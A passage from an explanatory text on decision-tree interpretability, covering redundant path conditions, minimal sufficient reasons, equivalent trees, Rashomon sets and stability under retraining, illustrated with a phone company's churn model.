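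### Forests and boosted trees

In a random forest or a boosted model, Ana has a path through every tree, so her prediction has 300 paths if the model has 300 trees.

A program can join these paths into one long rule. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) does this for forests by combining the conditions from the trees that voted for the winning label. While all those conditions hold, those trees keep voting the same way, so the label is certain. The rule is quick to compute but can be nearly useless. In the paper's example, a forest identifies orchids from four features, and the rule for one flower repeats all four entries in that flower's record.

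Shortening such a rule is much harder than shortening a path. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compares how hard it is to answer several questions about one prediction.

| Question | Single tree | Many trees |
|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features enough to fix the label? | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of features whose change could alter the label? | polynomial time | NP-complete |
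| What is the smallest set that is enough to fix the label? | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete |

Researchers know of no efficient method for any of the complete problems, and they believe that those in $\Sigma_2^P$ are harder than those in NP. The difficulty comes from combining the trees. In a single tree, a program can check a set of features by removing the branches that the fixed values rule out and seeing whether the remaining leaves all have the same label. In a forest, some trees can change their votes without affecting the result, so the program has to find out whether any single altered customer could change enough votes to alter it. The number of leaf combinations multiplies with each added tree.

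Bassan and colleagues show that all these questions stay hard even if the size of each tree is capped at a constant, as long as the number of trees can grow. Limiting the number of trees helps more. Ordyniak and colleagues describe how to merge a few trees into one by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, continuing with the third, and labeling each final leaf by majority vote. Three trees with 8 leaves each become one tree with at most 512 leaves, and Ana again has a single path. But 100 such trees could produce $8^{100}$ leaves, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

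Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are computationally better than many shallow ones. This is useful for designing a small ensemble but offers little help with the usual kind, because even ten trees with 50 leaves each could merge into a single tree with almost $10^{17}$ leaves. That is a worst case, and researchers do compute explanations for real ensembles by translating the ensembles into logical formulas for specialized solvers. A company could also use a surrogate tree instead.

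### A formal test that trees pass

Merry and colleagues defend the traditional view that trees are inherently explainable, and they propose a test for whether a model is. In their framework, an explanation makes a claim about each part of a model and gives evidence that the part behaves as claimed. These claims must cover the whole model, and further claims must explain how the parts work together. A model is inherently explainable if such an explanation exists, and explained once someone has produced it.

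Decision trees easily pass the test for explainability. Each path has one claim, the guarantee described earlier, and the path itself is the evidence for it. Another claim, that exactly one path matches any case, combines them. The phone company's tree has four paths, so it needs five claims, and Ana's path supplies one of them. Merry and colleagues present the test as sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it may still be explainable. They also stress that a model can be fully explainable and still be wrong about the world.

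Merry and colleagues' discussion of large models raises a difficulty for large trees. They consider a regression that adds up the contributions of 10,000 features. They doubt that such a model is explainable in any useful sense unless its features fall into meaningful groups, because knowing that the contributions add up tells most people almost nothing. A tree with 10,000 leaves seems to have the same problem. "Exactly one path matches" is true and brief, but it leaves the reader with 10,000 rules. Merry and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, although they accept that a tree fails if nobody can formulate the claim for one of its paths. The large tree still has an advantage over the regression, because explaining one customer's prediction may take only a short path.

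*Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) rejects the traditional view altogether because a path can contain any number of unnecessary features. This does not contradict the test result, because the test checks whether the claim about a path is correct, and a correct claim can still include unnecessary features, as Ana's does.

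## Conditions on the path that the prediction does not need

Ana's path has three conditions, one of which is "fewer than 4 support calls". Her contract and short tenure guarantee her label regardless of her call count, so the call condition is redundant and the company could drop it from the explanation.

The test on calls still matters for month-to-month customers with a tenure of 12 months or more. It separates "leaves" from "stays" in that group, so removing it would change some of their labels. A test can therefore be essential on one path even if its condition is redundant on the path next to it.

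### Minimal sufficient reasons

The sufficient reasons defined earlier fix a customer's exact values, but Izza and colleagues also build them from the conditions on the path. Take a set $S$ of conditions from her path, with repeated tests of one feature merged into a single condition. $S$ is a sufficient reason if every possible customer $z$ who meets it gets Ana's label:

$$z \text{ meets } S \;\Rightarrow\; f(z) = f(\text{Ana}) \quad \text{for every } z.$$

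It is a minimal sufficient reason if the guarantee fails as soon as any one condition goes:

$$\text{for every } c \in S \text{ there is a } z \text{ that meets } S \setminus \{c\} \text{ and has } f(z) \neq f(\text{Ana}).$$

To check whether a sufficient reason $S$ contains a smaller one, it is enough to test removing each condition separately. Adding a condition to a sufficient reason only narrows the group of customers it covers, so the guarantee still holds. If a smaller sufficient reason left out several of the conditions in $S$, removing just one of those conditions would therefore also leave a sufficient reason. For a path with ten conditions, this means 10 checks instead of 1,023.

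Every path contains at least one minimal sufficient reason, because the whole path is sufficient and a program can remove conditions until it can remove no more without losing the guarantee. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, prove that a sufficient explanation always exists when all cases have the same fixed size, as they do in a customer table, but may not exist for texts or molecules. For example, if an explanation has to be a stretch of text, nothing in the review "great" can guarantee a positive label, because the negative review "not great" contains the same word.

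### Two ways to find one

The search described earlier for the whole tree, which drops one feature at a time, also works on the conditions in a path. After removing a condition, the program starts at the root and follows every branch that the remaining conditions allow. If it reaches a leaf with a different label, it puts the condition back.

| Condition tried | Conditions still in force | Leaves within reach | Outcome |
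|---|---|---|---|
| Month-to-month | under 4 calls, under 12 months | annual ("stays"), Ana's ("leaves") | keep |
| Under 4 calls | month-to-month, under 12 months | Ben's ("leaves"), Ana's ("leaves") | drop |
| Under 12 months | month-to-month | Ben's ("leaves"), Ana's ("leaves"), long tenure ("stays") | keep |

This leaves two conditions, a month-to-month contract and a tenure under 12 months. Ana's path covered 48 combinations of calls and tenure, while the shorter rule covers the same 12 values of tenure with any number of calls. The search is fast because each check visits each node at most once. A path with ten features in a tree with 500 nodes needs at most 5,000 node visits.

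The other method starts from the two leaves labelled "stays". For each one, the program lists the conditions on Ana's path that rule it out. Only her contract rules out the annual leaf, and only her tenure rules out the leaf for long-standing month-to-month customers, because those customers also made few calls. A sufficient reason must contain at least one condition from every list, or a customer who meets it could still reach a "stays" leaf. A set with at least one condition from every list is called a hitting set, and the minimal hitting sets are exactly the minimal sufficient reasons.

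Each of Ana's lists has a single entry, so contract and tenure are her path's only minimal sufficient reason. Longer lists leave a choice. If one list had been contract and tenure, and the other tenure and calls, then tenure would have been enough, and so would contract and calls together. (The lists also lead to contrastive explanations, which name features whose change could alter the label.)

When applied this way, both methods use only conditions on the path. They would not reveal that Ben's contract and tenure also determine his label, because his path has no condition on tenure.

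Dropping or keeping all of a feature's conditions together can also leave some redundancy behind. Izza and colleagues discuss a small published tree that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. One of its paths leads to "yes" for people aged 18 to 25 with no juvenile crimes and 2 or 3 prior offenses, where the range for prior offenses comes from two separate tests. The juvenile record is redundant, so it can be dropped. The range "2 or 3 prior offenses" stays, although "at least 2" would be a better reason because people in that age group with 4 or more get the same label. Izza and colleagues leave the search for wider ranges to future work.

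### Why trees produce redundant conditions

The phone company's tree has two minimal reasons for "leaves": a month-to-month contract with at least 4 calls, and a month-to-month contract with a tenure under 12 months. Ben meets both, but a customer can follow only one path through a tree, so the other path needs an extra condition that excludes him. On Ana's path, that condition is "fewer than 4 calls".

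Rearranging the three tests cannot remove all the redundant conditions. In a tree without any, every path to "leaves" would have to be one of the two minimal reasons. The tree would need both reasons to cover every customer predicted to leave, but a customer can satisfy both and can follow only one path. Izza and colleagues prove more generally that a tree is free of redundant conditions only if non-overlapping minimal reasons can describe all of its labels. They argue that trees learned from real data are very unlikely to meet this requirement.

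They also prove that the redundancy can be as large as the number of features allows. Suppose there are $m$ yes-or-no features, and the label is positive when at least one is "yes". Every tree that labels all cases correctly then has a path with $m$ conditions where one would be enough.

The proof follows the "no" branch at every test. While any feature remains untested, the label is undetermined, because a "yes" on that feature would make it positive and a "no" might not. The tree must therefore test all $m$ features on this path. A "yes" at the last test leads to a positive leaf, whose path has $m-1$ "no" answers and one "yes". That "yes" alone guarantees the label, so the "no" answers are unnecessary. Since the argument works for any order of tests, even the smallest correct tree has such a path.

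Redundant conditions matter more when more cases follow the long paths. If there are 20 features and each is independently "yes" half the time, half of all cases finish after one test, and only about one in a million follows the path with 19 redundant conditions. If each feature is instead "yes" in only 1% of cases, as might happen in an alarm system that checks a long list of unlikely faults, the positive cases spread almost evenly over the 20 positive leaves. Their paths then have about ten conditions on average, nine of them redundant.

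*On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) gives an earlier, slightly different example, in which the label is positive when both features in at least one pair are "yes". With two pairs, the path for a case with the answers yes, no, yes, yes has all four conditions, though the second pair is enough for the prediction. Removing any node from that tree would make it less accurate. Redundant conditions can therefore appear even in a well-built tree, and pruning will not reliably remove them.

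### How often it happens

Izza and colleagues trained trees on public datasets with two learning tools and checked every path for redundant features, meaning features the prediction did not need. One tool, from the company Interpretable AI, searches for optimal trees, which they limited to a depth of 6. They ran the other, ITI (Incremental Tree Induction), with pruning, and it often grew much deeper trees. On average, 32.1% of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees had at least one redundant feature.

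The ITI rows below come from Izza and colleagues in 2020, because the 2022 paper prints the same table of results for both tools, evidently by mistake. The 2020 paper has separate figures for ITI, which average 48% over the 30 datasets it lists, close to the reported average of 46.9%. Both papers report the same averages, although one counts 80 datasets and the other 67, so the averages probably date from the earlier version.

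| Data | Tool | Paths | Redundant paths | Feature space they cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Interpretable AI | 23 | 73% | 80% |
| Lending | ITI | 254 | 69% | 80% |
| German credit | Interpretable AI | 13 | 38% | 10% |
| German credit | ITI | 50 | 46% | 13% |
| Handwritten digits | Interpretable AI | 61 | 0% | 0% |
| Handwritten digits | ITI | 469 | 25% | 86% |

The last column gives the share of all possible combinations of feature values that follow a redundant path. The share among real applicants can differ, because some combinations are common and others never occur. In the phone company's tree, two of the four paths are redundant. One is Ana's, and the other is the path for month-to-month customers with few calls and a long tenure. The condition on contract type is unnecessary in that second path because annual customers also get "stays". The two paths covered 400 of the 1,000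 past customers.

Trees with many labels tend to have less redundancy. In the Interpretable AI tree for recognizing letters, which has 26 labels, only 1% of paths were redundant. This is probably because a condition can be dropped only if every leaf that becomes reachable without it has the predicted label, which seldom happens with 26 labels. A tree that predicts only whether a customer will leave or stay is likely to have more redundancy.

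Deep trees show the largest reductions. For the insurance dataset coil2000, Izza and colleagues report a path of length 10 whose minimal sufficient reasons have 2 to 4 features, 3.8 on average. In a tree for thyroid disease, a path of length 40 shrinks to 5 or 6 features. They conclude that redundant features can outnumber necessary ones by more than seven to one.

That ratio is too high, because the lengths count repeated tests of the same feature. One path in their income-prediction tree has 16 tests, although the dataset has only 12 features. The thyroid dataset has 21 features in a later study, so merging the repeated tests of each feature would reduce its path of 40 tests to at most 21 conditions, and the redundant conditions can outnumber the rest by at most about three to one. Part of the reduction therefore comes from merging, which loses no information. The insurance dataset has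 85 features, so the ten tests on its path may all use different ones.

Trees optimized for size also have redundant paths. Some tools search for optimal sparse trees, which are accurate trees with as few leaves as possible. In four published trees from these tools, between 55% and 75% of the paths were redundant, though each tree has only 5 to 9 leaves, so a single path changes the percentage considerably. On one dataset, 55% of the 9 paths in an optimal sparse tree were redundant, compared with 62% of the 16 paths in a CART tree. Izza and colleagues also list 24 example trees from textbooks and papers, all with at least one redundant path. In one of them, from the first chapter of the 1984 book on CART, two of the four paths are redundant. The 24 trees are not a random sample, but they show that the problem occurs even in trees that experts chose as clear illustrations.

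In *From Decision Trees to Explained Decision Sets*, the later study that includes the thyroid data, Huang and Marques-Silva counted redundant conditions rather than redundant paths. In trees up to 9 tests deep for 44 datasets, about a quarter of the conditions were redundant on average. One dataset is called "churn", the usual business term for customers leaving. Its tree had 47 paths with 303 conditions in total. Removing the redundant conditions left 178 conditions in 43 rules. There are fewer rules than paths because a few paths shrank to the same rule. The average fell from 6.4 conditions per path to 4.1 per rule.

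Huang and Marques-Silva propose giving people these shorter rules in place of the tree. Two rules with different labels can never apply to the same customer, since each guarantees its label and the tree gives everyone only one. Every customer also meets at least one rule, because they still meet whatever remains of their path. For the phone company, the result would be four rules with seven conditions instead of nine:

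- annual contract: stays
- month-to-month and at least 4 calls: leaves
- month-to-month and under 12 months: leaves
- under 4 calls and at least 12 months: stays

Ben now meets the conditions of two rules, both of which predict "leaves". His label is therefore unchanged, but his score is 80% and Ana's is 60%, so the rule they both meet cannot determine a score.

### A condition can be redundant for the label and necessary for the score

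These experiments all concern labels. If the phone company also shows Ana her score of 60%, every condition on her path is necessary for that score. Her score would be 10% with an annual contract, 80% with more calls, and 20% with a longer tenure.

Likewise, no feature on a path is redundant for the score in any tree whose leaves all have different scores. If one tested feature changes so that the customer fails a test on it, the customer lands in a different leaf with a different score, even though the conditions on all the other features still hold. A feature can be redundant only when the company turns the scores into labels and treats 60% and 80% as the same result.

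Which conditions are redundant depends on the cut-off. The cut-off so far has been 50%, but the company might choose a low one for sending a cheap email and a high one for offering a free phone. At 70%, only Ben's leaf is still labelled "leaves", and Ana's label becomes "stays". Her few calls alone guarantee that label, whatever her contract and tenure.

| What the company reports | Ana's result | Minimal sufficient reason from her path |
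|---|---|---|
| "leaves" above 15% | leaves | contract |
| "leaves" above 50% | leaves | contract and tenure |
| "leaves" above 70% | stays | calls |
| the exact score | 60% | contract, calls and tenure |

At a cut-off of 50%, "fewer than 4 calls" is the only condition on Ana's path that the prediction does not need. If the cut-off is raised to 70%, it becomes the only condition the prediction needs, although her path is the same. It also becomes a more sensible reason, since few calls are a better sign that a customer will stay than that she will leave. A company that stores shortened reasons therefore has to recompute them whenever it changes the cut-off.

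### Several reasons for one path

A path can have many minimal sufficient reasons, and in the worst case their number grows exponentially with the number of features. The insurance path with ten tests has 39. A condition that appears in all 39 is indispensable, and one that appears in none is irrelevant. Whether a condition that appears in only 20 of them is redundant depends on the reason chosen.

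Izza and colleagues suggest that listing several reasons can help people understand a prediction. Few customers would read all 39, so someone has to choose, and a company could choose the reason that is least embarrassing. A natural rule would be to show the shortest reason, but finding it is NP-hard, and the drop-one method can miss it, as it did for the annual customer earlier. Izza and colleagues address this by using a solver to look for the smallest hitting set.

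### Reasons that hold most of the time

A single exception can keep a condition in a reason, however few customers it affects. Bassan and colleagues note the common criticism that strict reasons can become too large to be informative. The usual remedy is the looser requirement mentioned earlier, a target probability in place of a guarantee. For a single customer $x$, a set of features $S$ then counts as a reason if

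$$\Pr\big(f(z) = f(x) \mid z_S = x_S\big) \ge \delta,$$

where $z$ is a randomly drawn customer and $\delta$ is a target such as 95%.

The drawback is that adding a condition can now lower the probability. This happens in the phone company's records if we use the conditions on Ana's path in place of her exact values. Of the 500 past month-to-month customers, 250 were in leaves labeled "leaves", so her contract alone gives a probability of 50%. Adding "fewer than 4 calls" lowers it to 150 out of 400, or 37.5%, because it excludes the 100 customers in Ben's leaf, which is labeled "leaves". Adding her tenure then raises it to 100%.

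The drop-one method relies on a set of conditions that reaches the target still reaching it when more conditions are added. Otherwise, removing any one condition from a set can make it miss the target even though the set contains a much smaller one that reaches it. This is why even a minimal reason is hard to find when the guarantee is probabilistic.

Probabilistic reasons can also contradict one another. Huang and Marques-Silva describe a small tree with two rules for opposite labels. One rule is always right, and the other is right for 15 of the 16 combinations of values it covers. The remaining combination meets both rules, so a customer with those values could receive a reason for either label. They suggest keeping the tree in this case and attaching each shorter reason to its leaf, so that the path still determines which reason applies.

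### Impossible customers and incomplete records

The definition of a sufficient reason covers every combination of feature values, including some that cannot occur. Suppose the phone company sold annual contracts only to people who had been customers for at least a year. Ana's reason includes her contract only to exclude new customers with annual contracts. No such customers would exist, so her tenure alone would be a sufficient reason.

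Izza and colleagues allow for this by writing the search as a set of simple if-then statements, known as Horn clauses. The company can add facts of the same form, such as "if tenure is under 12 months, the contract is month-to-month", and the search remains efficient. But the shorter reason is guaranteed only while the added fact is true. If the company began offering annual contracts to new customers, the reason would become false even though the tree had not changed.

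State and colleagues object instead that explanation tools usually require a fully specified case. A manager may want to ask about a type of customer, or about someone whose record has gaps. State and colleagues' tool, REASONX, accepts such questions and returns the conditions under which each label would follow.

This objection holds against reasons built from exact values but is weaker against reasons built from a path. "Month-to-month and under 12 months" already describes a customer with an unknown number of calls. If the company lost Ana's call count, it could send her down either branch of that test and she would still get "leaves". If it knew only her contract, no sufficient reason would exist, because her label would be undetermined. The useful answer would then be that she gets "leaves" if she has made at least 4 calls or has a tenure under 12 months, which a tool like REASONX can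 work out.

### Whether redundancy makes trees uninterpretable

Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not count as interpretable "as long as interpretability of decision trees equates with succinctness of explanations". The argument depends on this qualification, but in a shorter account of the work, *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees (Extended Abstract)*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva leave it out and call the belief that trees are interpretable a misconception.

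Huang and Marques-Silva defend the emphasis on brevity by noting that if length did not matter, a customer's entire record would be a perfectly good explanation. Brevity is therefore part of what makes an explanation useful, but it is not the only part. If it were, a neural network would be more interpretable than a tree whenever the network's predictions had shorter sufficient reasons, even if only a specialized solver could find those reasons and nobody could follow the network's calculations.

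Ana's prediction meets Lipton's criterion of simulatability even with the redundant condition. Checking the shorter reason takes more work than following the path, because the reader has to confirm that its conditions rule out every "stays" leaf. This is easy with two such leaves, but in the lending tree with 254 paths most people would have to trust the program.

Redundant conditions matter more in deep trees than in shallow ones. In the lending tree with a maximum depth of 6, redundant paths could lose a quarter of their features on average, which is one or two at most. Few readers would find five conditions much easier to understand than six. But when Izza and colleagues manually examined a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease, they found that at least 10 of the 19 conditions on one of its longest paths were redundant.

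A better argument against showing the bare path is that people may assume every condition on it mattered. Izza and colleagues give the example of a published tree for diagnosing the most severe form of meningitis without invasive tests. One path leads to a positive diagnosis for patients over 5 years old in "zone 0" who have no stiff neck, no vomiting and no petechiae (small spots of bleeding under the skin). Only the age and zone conditions are needed, because the tree gives the diagnosis to every patient over 5 in zone 0, with or without those symptoms. Izza and colleagues regard this as a probable fault in the tree. It is much easier to notice in a rule with two conditions than in a path with five, where a doctor might suppose that the combination of missing symptoms pointed to something.

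Izza and colleagues conclude that trees can be called interpretable because rigorous explanations of them are easy to compute, not because their paths are short, and their results support this more modest claim. Removing the redundant conditions took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for the Interpretable AI trees, which had taken 70 seconds to train, and 0.29 seconds for the ITI trees. The same task is far harder for a forest.

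The phone company could combine the two explanations by showing Ana all three conditions, with "fewer than 4 calls" in gray and a note that this condition does not affect her label. Ana would then see which tests the program ran and which of them her label depends on.

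## Trees that agree on every prediction but give different paths

Suppose an analyst builds a second tree from the same 1,000 customers. It also tests the contract first, but for month-to-month customers it tests tenure before calls. If the tenure is under 12 months, it predicts "leaves" without testing calls. Otherwise, it predicts "leaves" only if the customer has made at least 4 calls. This tenure-first tree gives every possible customer the same label as the original, calls-first tree, because both predict "leaves" for month-to-month customers who have made at least 4 calls or have a tenure under 12 months, and "stays" for everyone else.

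| | Calls-first tree | Tenure-first tree |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's path | month-to-month, at least 4 calls | month-to-month, under 12 months |
| Ben's score | 80% | 66% |
| Ana's path | month-to-month, under 4 calls, under 12 months | month-to-month, under 12 months |
| Ana's score | 60% | 66% |

Ben's two paths are the two minimal sufficient reasons for "leaves" found earlier, so neither has a redundant condition. Simplifying the paths therefore cannot determine which reason to give him. His path depends on the order of the tests as well as the function the tree computes, and the labels give no reason to prefer one order.

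The tenure-first tree removes Ana's redundant condition but introduces another. Long-standing month-to-month customers with many calls now have "12 months or more" on their path, although the tree would predict "leaves" for them at any tenure.

Two trees are predictively equivalent if they agree on the label of every possible case. Counting only trees in which every test can affect the label, exactly six trees built from these three tests are equivalent to the phone company's. Ben's path includes the calls test in three of them and the tenure test in the other three.

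The scores differ because the trees' leaves group past customers differently. Of the 100 month-to-month customers with at least 4 calls, 40 had a tenure under 12 months, and 36 of those 40 left. The tenure-first tree puts these 40 in a leaf with the 150 short-tenure customers who made fewer than 4 calls, so 126 of the 190 people in that leaf left. Ben's scores of 80% and 66% are both correct for their groups, but 90% of the 40 people who matched him on all three tests left. The trees also give the same labels only at some cut-offs. With a cut-off of 70%, the calls-first tree would label Ben "leaves" and the tenure-first tree would label him "stays".

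### Reducing a tree to a formula

McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, propose describing a tree by a logical formula in which the order of the tests plays no part. Their program writes each path to a given label as a list of conditions joined by "and", then joins the paths with "or". For "leaves", the calls-first tree gives

$$(\text{monthly} \wedge \text{calls} \ge 4) \;\vee\; (\text{monthly} \wedge \text{calls} < 4 \wedge \text{tenure} < 12).$$

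The program then simplifies this formula with the Quine–McCluskey method, which dates from the 1950s. The method finds every minimal sufficient reason for the label and picks the smallest collection of them that covers all the cases. The result here is

$$(\text{monthly} \wedge \text{calls} \ge 4) \;\vee\; (\text{monthly} \wedge \text{tenure} < 12).$$

The tenure-first tree starts from a different formula but reduces to the same one. McTavish and colleagues prove that two trees reduce to the same formula exactly when they are predictively equivalent, and that no part of the formula contains a redundant condition. Ben meets both parts of the formula, so it shows two reasons for his prediction, while his path through each tree shows only one.

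The shortest formula can leave out some reasons. Suppose a tree checks feature A, then checks B if A is "yes" and C if A is "no", and predicts a positive label whenever the second answer is "yes". "A and B" and "not A and C" cover every positive case, so the shortest formula needs only those two. But "B and C" is also a minimal sufficient reason, because it guarantees a positive prediction whatever A is. When McTavish and colleagues need every reason, they use a longer formula that lists them all, called the Blake canonical form.

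The formula also shows a weakness in the usual importance ranking, which can depend on the order in which the tree tests the features. In an example from McTavish and colleagues, the label is positive when two features are both "yes", and each feature is "yes" half the time. Whichever feature the tree tests second gets twice the importance of the other, although both affect the label in the same way. In the phone company's case, the effect is small but still changes the ranking. Calls rank above tenure in the calls-first tree, by 27% to 25%, and below it in the tenure-first tree, by 24% to 26%.

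A more practical difference between the trees appears when data are missing. If the company loses Ben's call count, a program following the calls-first tree cannot complete his second test, while one following the tenure-first tree never needs the number. If the company loses his tenure instead, only the program following the calls-first tree can label him. A program using the formula can label him "leaves" in either case, because one of his two reasons still holds. McTavish and colleagues tested this on four datasets, using trees with at most three tests on a path and erasing each yes-or-no feature with a probability of 50%. The formula determined the label for 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as following the path did. Several of those features can come from one measurement, such as age cut at different points. When the researchers erased whole measurements instead, the formula determined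 the label for fewer cases, but still a substantial share.

The same reasoning can save money when features cost money to collect, as with medical tests. McTavish and colleagues trained a program that chooses which feature to obtain next and stops as soon as any sufficient reason holds. The program lowered the average cost on all four main datasets without changing any predictions.

### A faster way to compare two trees

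Marques-Silva and Ignatiev agree that finding equivalent trees is useful but object to using Quine–McCluskey for it, mainly because of the computation required. They construct a family of trees with $r$ pairs of yes-or-no features and one extra feature. For a case where every answer is "yes", the label can change only if the extra feature changes or both features in some pair do. A minimal sufficient reason must therefore contain the extra feature and one feature from each pair, which allows $2^r$ combinations. The tree has only $6r+3$ nodes. With 20 pairs, Quine–McCluskey has to list more than a million reasons for a tree of 123 nodes.

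They also question whether the method always gives the right answer, because a function can have several shortest formulas. Suppose the label is positive exactly when three yes-or-no features A, B and C are not all the same. One shortest formula is "A and not B, or B and not C, or C and not A". Another is "B and not A, or C and not B, or A and not C". If a program produced one formula for the first tree and the other for the second, it would wrongly report that the trees differ.

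McTavish and colleagues prevent this by sorting the inputs and requiring the program to make the same choices every time. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev accept that the method is correct under those conditions, but they point out that nobody has formally proved that the software always makes the same choices. They do not report a case where it failed to. A program could avoid both requirements by comparing complete lists of minimal reasons, since every function has only one such list.

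Their own method needs no formula. It compares each path in one tree with every path in the other tree that has a different label. The trees are equivalent exactly when the paths in every such pair contradict each other, because otherwise some possible customer could follow both paths and get different labels. The phone company's two trees have eight such pairs, and the paths in each pair contradict each other. For example, Ben's path in the calls-first tree requires at least 4 calls, while the tenure-first tree's path for long-standing month-to-month customers who get "stays" requires fewer than 4.

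Marques-Silva and Ignatiev timed both approaches on their constructed trees, using a laptop.

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Simplify with Quine–McCluskey | 33 | 40 seconds |
| Simplify with Quine–McCluskey | 39 | 46 minutes |
| Simplify with Quine–McCluskey | 45 | stopped after 42 hours |
| Compare the paths of two trees | 1,203 | 4 seconds |
| Compare the paths of two trees | 6,003 | 8 minutes |

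The comparison slightly favors the new method. The two trees in each path test differed in the label of one leaf, so the program could stop when it found a conflict. Confirming that two trees are equivalent requires checking every pair. The researchers also designed these trees to have as many reasons as possible. But the problem also occurs with ordinary data. When McTavish and colleagues tried trees up to five tests deep, the simplification failed to finish within 12 hours on two datasets, and they had to skip it for the larger formulas. For missing data, they also give a much faster algorithm that works directly on the tree. A company with a four-leaf tree can use any of these methods, but comparing paths is the better choice for a tree with hundreds of leaves.

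Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also prove that equivalent trees have the same sufficient reasons. Ben's full set of reasons therefore depends only on the function the tree computes, while the reason on his path depends on which tree the company uses.

The company could therefore give Ben the same reason from either tree by starting from his whole record instead of his path and trying to drop his features in a fixed order. If it always tries tenure before calls, it will drop his tenure and keep his contract and calls, whichever tree it uses. The company still has to choose the order, but it does so openly and uses the same order for everyone.

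### Trees that are almost as good

Some trees agree on every prediction, but more often a company could choose among many trees that have similar accuracy and disagree about some customers. Researchers call the set of all models that perform nearly as well as the best one the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. For trees, they usually measure performance with the kind of score used in pruning, the error rate plus a penalty for each leaf, and include every tree whose score is within a fixed margin of the lowest.

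McTavish and colleagues used a penalty of 0.01 per leaf and a margin of 0.02. With those settings, the phone company's set would include these four trees, as long as no tree has a penalized loss below 0.220.

| Tests, in order | Errors in 1,000 | Leaves | Cost | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, calls, tenure | 180 | 4 | 0.220 | leaves | leaves, because of calls |
| Contract, tenure, calls | 180 | 4 | 0.220 | leaves | leaves, because of tenure |
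| Contract, tenure | 208 | 3 | 0.238 | leaves | leaves, because of tenure |
| Contract, calls | 210 | 3 | 0.240 | stays | leaves, because of calls |

All four trees predict "leaves" for Ben, but not all for the same reason. The last tree also changes Ana's predicted label, because it is the tree you would get by pruning away the tenure test.

McTavish and colleagues counted the trees in such sets for several public datasets, limiting each path to three tests. They then removed trees with a last test that gives the same label on both sides, and kept only one tree from each equivalent group.

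| What the trees predict | All trees | Without trivial last tests | Different functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrest after prison | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Accepting a coupon | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Breast cancer | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

Even without the trivial tests, about half the trees computed the same function as another tree. These duplicates can distort any conclusion drawn from the whole set, because each function counts once for every tree that expresses it. In an artificial example where McTavish and colleagues knew the true importance of each feature, removing the duplicates brought the estimates more than a fifth closer to the true values. But that still leaves dozens or thousands of different functions, any of which could plausibly be the company's model.

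Until recently, listing such a set was impractical for large problems. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, describe a program that finds nearly all the trees in the set much faster, by using quick estimates to discard tests that cannot lead to a good enough tree. On a churn dataset with 5,000 records and 472 yes-or-no features, it took 35 seconds, while an exact method took more than 34 hours. A company could use the program to check whether most of its good trees give Ben the same label or reason. For Heile and colleagues, the main attraction is being able to choose a tree with other aims in mind, such as avoiding a certain feature. But a company could also choose the tree whose explanations are most convenient for it.

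### How often retraining changes the tree

Companies usually train one tree and replace it when new data arrive. Changing just one of the phone company's 1,000 records can change the reason given for Ben's prediction. Among month-to-month customers, the test on calls lowers the average impurity to 0.428 and the test on tenure lowers it to 0.432, so CART picks calls. If one long-standing customer who made many calls and left had stayed instead, the averages would be 0.4304 for calls and 0.4302 for tenure, and CART would test tenure first. With a penalty of 0.01 per leaf, and if no other test did better, pruning would then produce exactly the tenure-first tree. Ben's path would change, but every customer's predicted label would stay the same.

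Not every tree is this close to a tie, so it matters how often changes happen in practice. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) separates two levels of stability: whether a test uses the same feature again and, if so, whether the threshold stays the same.

Small trees seem fairly stable when refitted. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) examined trees at most two tests deep, which form part of a larger model, and refitted each one five times on overlapping 80% samples of the data. For 87% of the trees, at least four of the five refits had the same top test. For 81%, at least four had the same structure, and for 71% all five did. When a rule recurred, its threshold varied little, with a median spread of 0.08 standard deviations. However, the agreement rates include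 trees with no tests, so some refits matched only because they had no tests.

Deeper trees are much less stable. *Approximation Trees* (2018) trained trees to imitate another model and repeated the procedure 100 times. With an ordinary fixed sample, nearly every six-layer tree had a different structure. Such a tree has up to 31 tests. If each test independently had a 95% chance of being the same after retraining, all 31 would match only about 20% of the time, since $0.95^{31} \approx 0.2$. One customer's path is more likely to stay the same because it has at most five tests. Under the same assumptions, all five would match about 77% of the time.

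Tests near the root tend to be the most stable. In *Beyond Point Prediction* (2026), single trees trained on different parts of a health dataset always used the two features that a random forest used most often, but the choice of most other features varied considerably. Yet the trees' predictions were about as stable as those of a method designed to produce a more consistent tree. Comparing only the predictions would therefore miss much of the change in the explanations.

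For this reason, some researchers measure the two separately. For example, *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026) trains 20 models on each dataset and compares the features they use, giving more weight to those near the root. It then checks whether the models make similar predictions for the same 100 cases.

*Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (Côté and Côté, 2026) points out that insurers have to retrain their models often because their contracts are short, and that experts may stop trusting a model whose interpretation keeps changing. Changing explanations could also mislead customers. If the phone company told Ben in June that his calls were the reason and in July that it was his tenure, he might reasonably conclude that something about him had changed.

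### Keeping the explanation stable

Suzuki tackles this problem by making the new tree's explanations part of the training. Earlier work on updates had mostly asked whether a new model still gets right the cases that the old one got right, a property called backward compatibility. Suzuki extends the idea to paths, using the boxes of lower and upper bounds described earlier. If $F(T,x)$ is the set of features with a bound in customer $x$'s box, the simplest measure of change between an old tree $T_1$ and a new tree $T_2$ is

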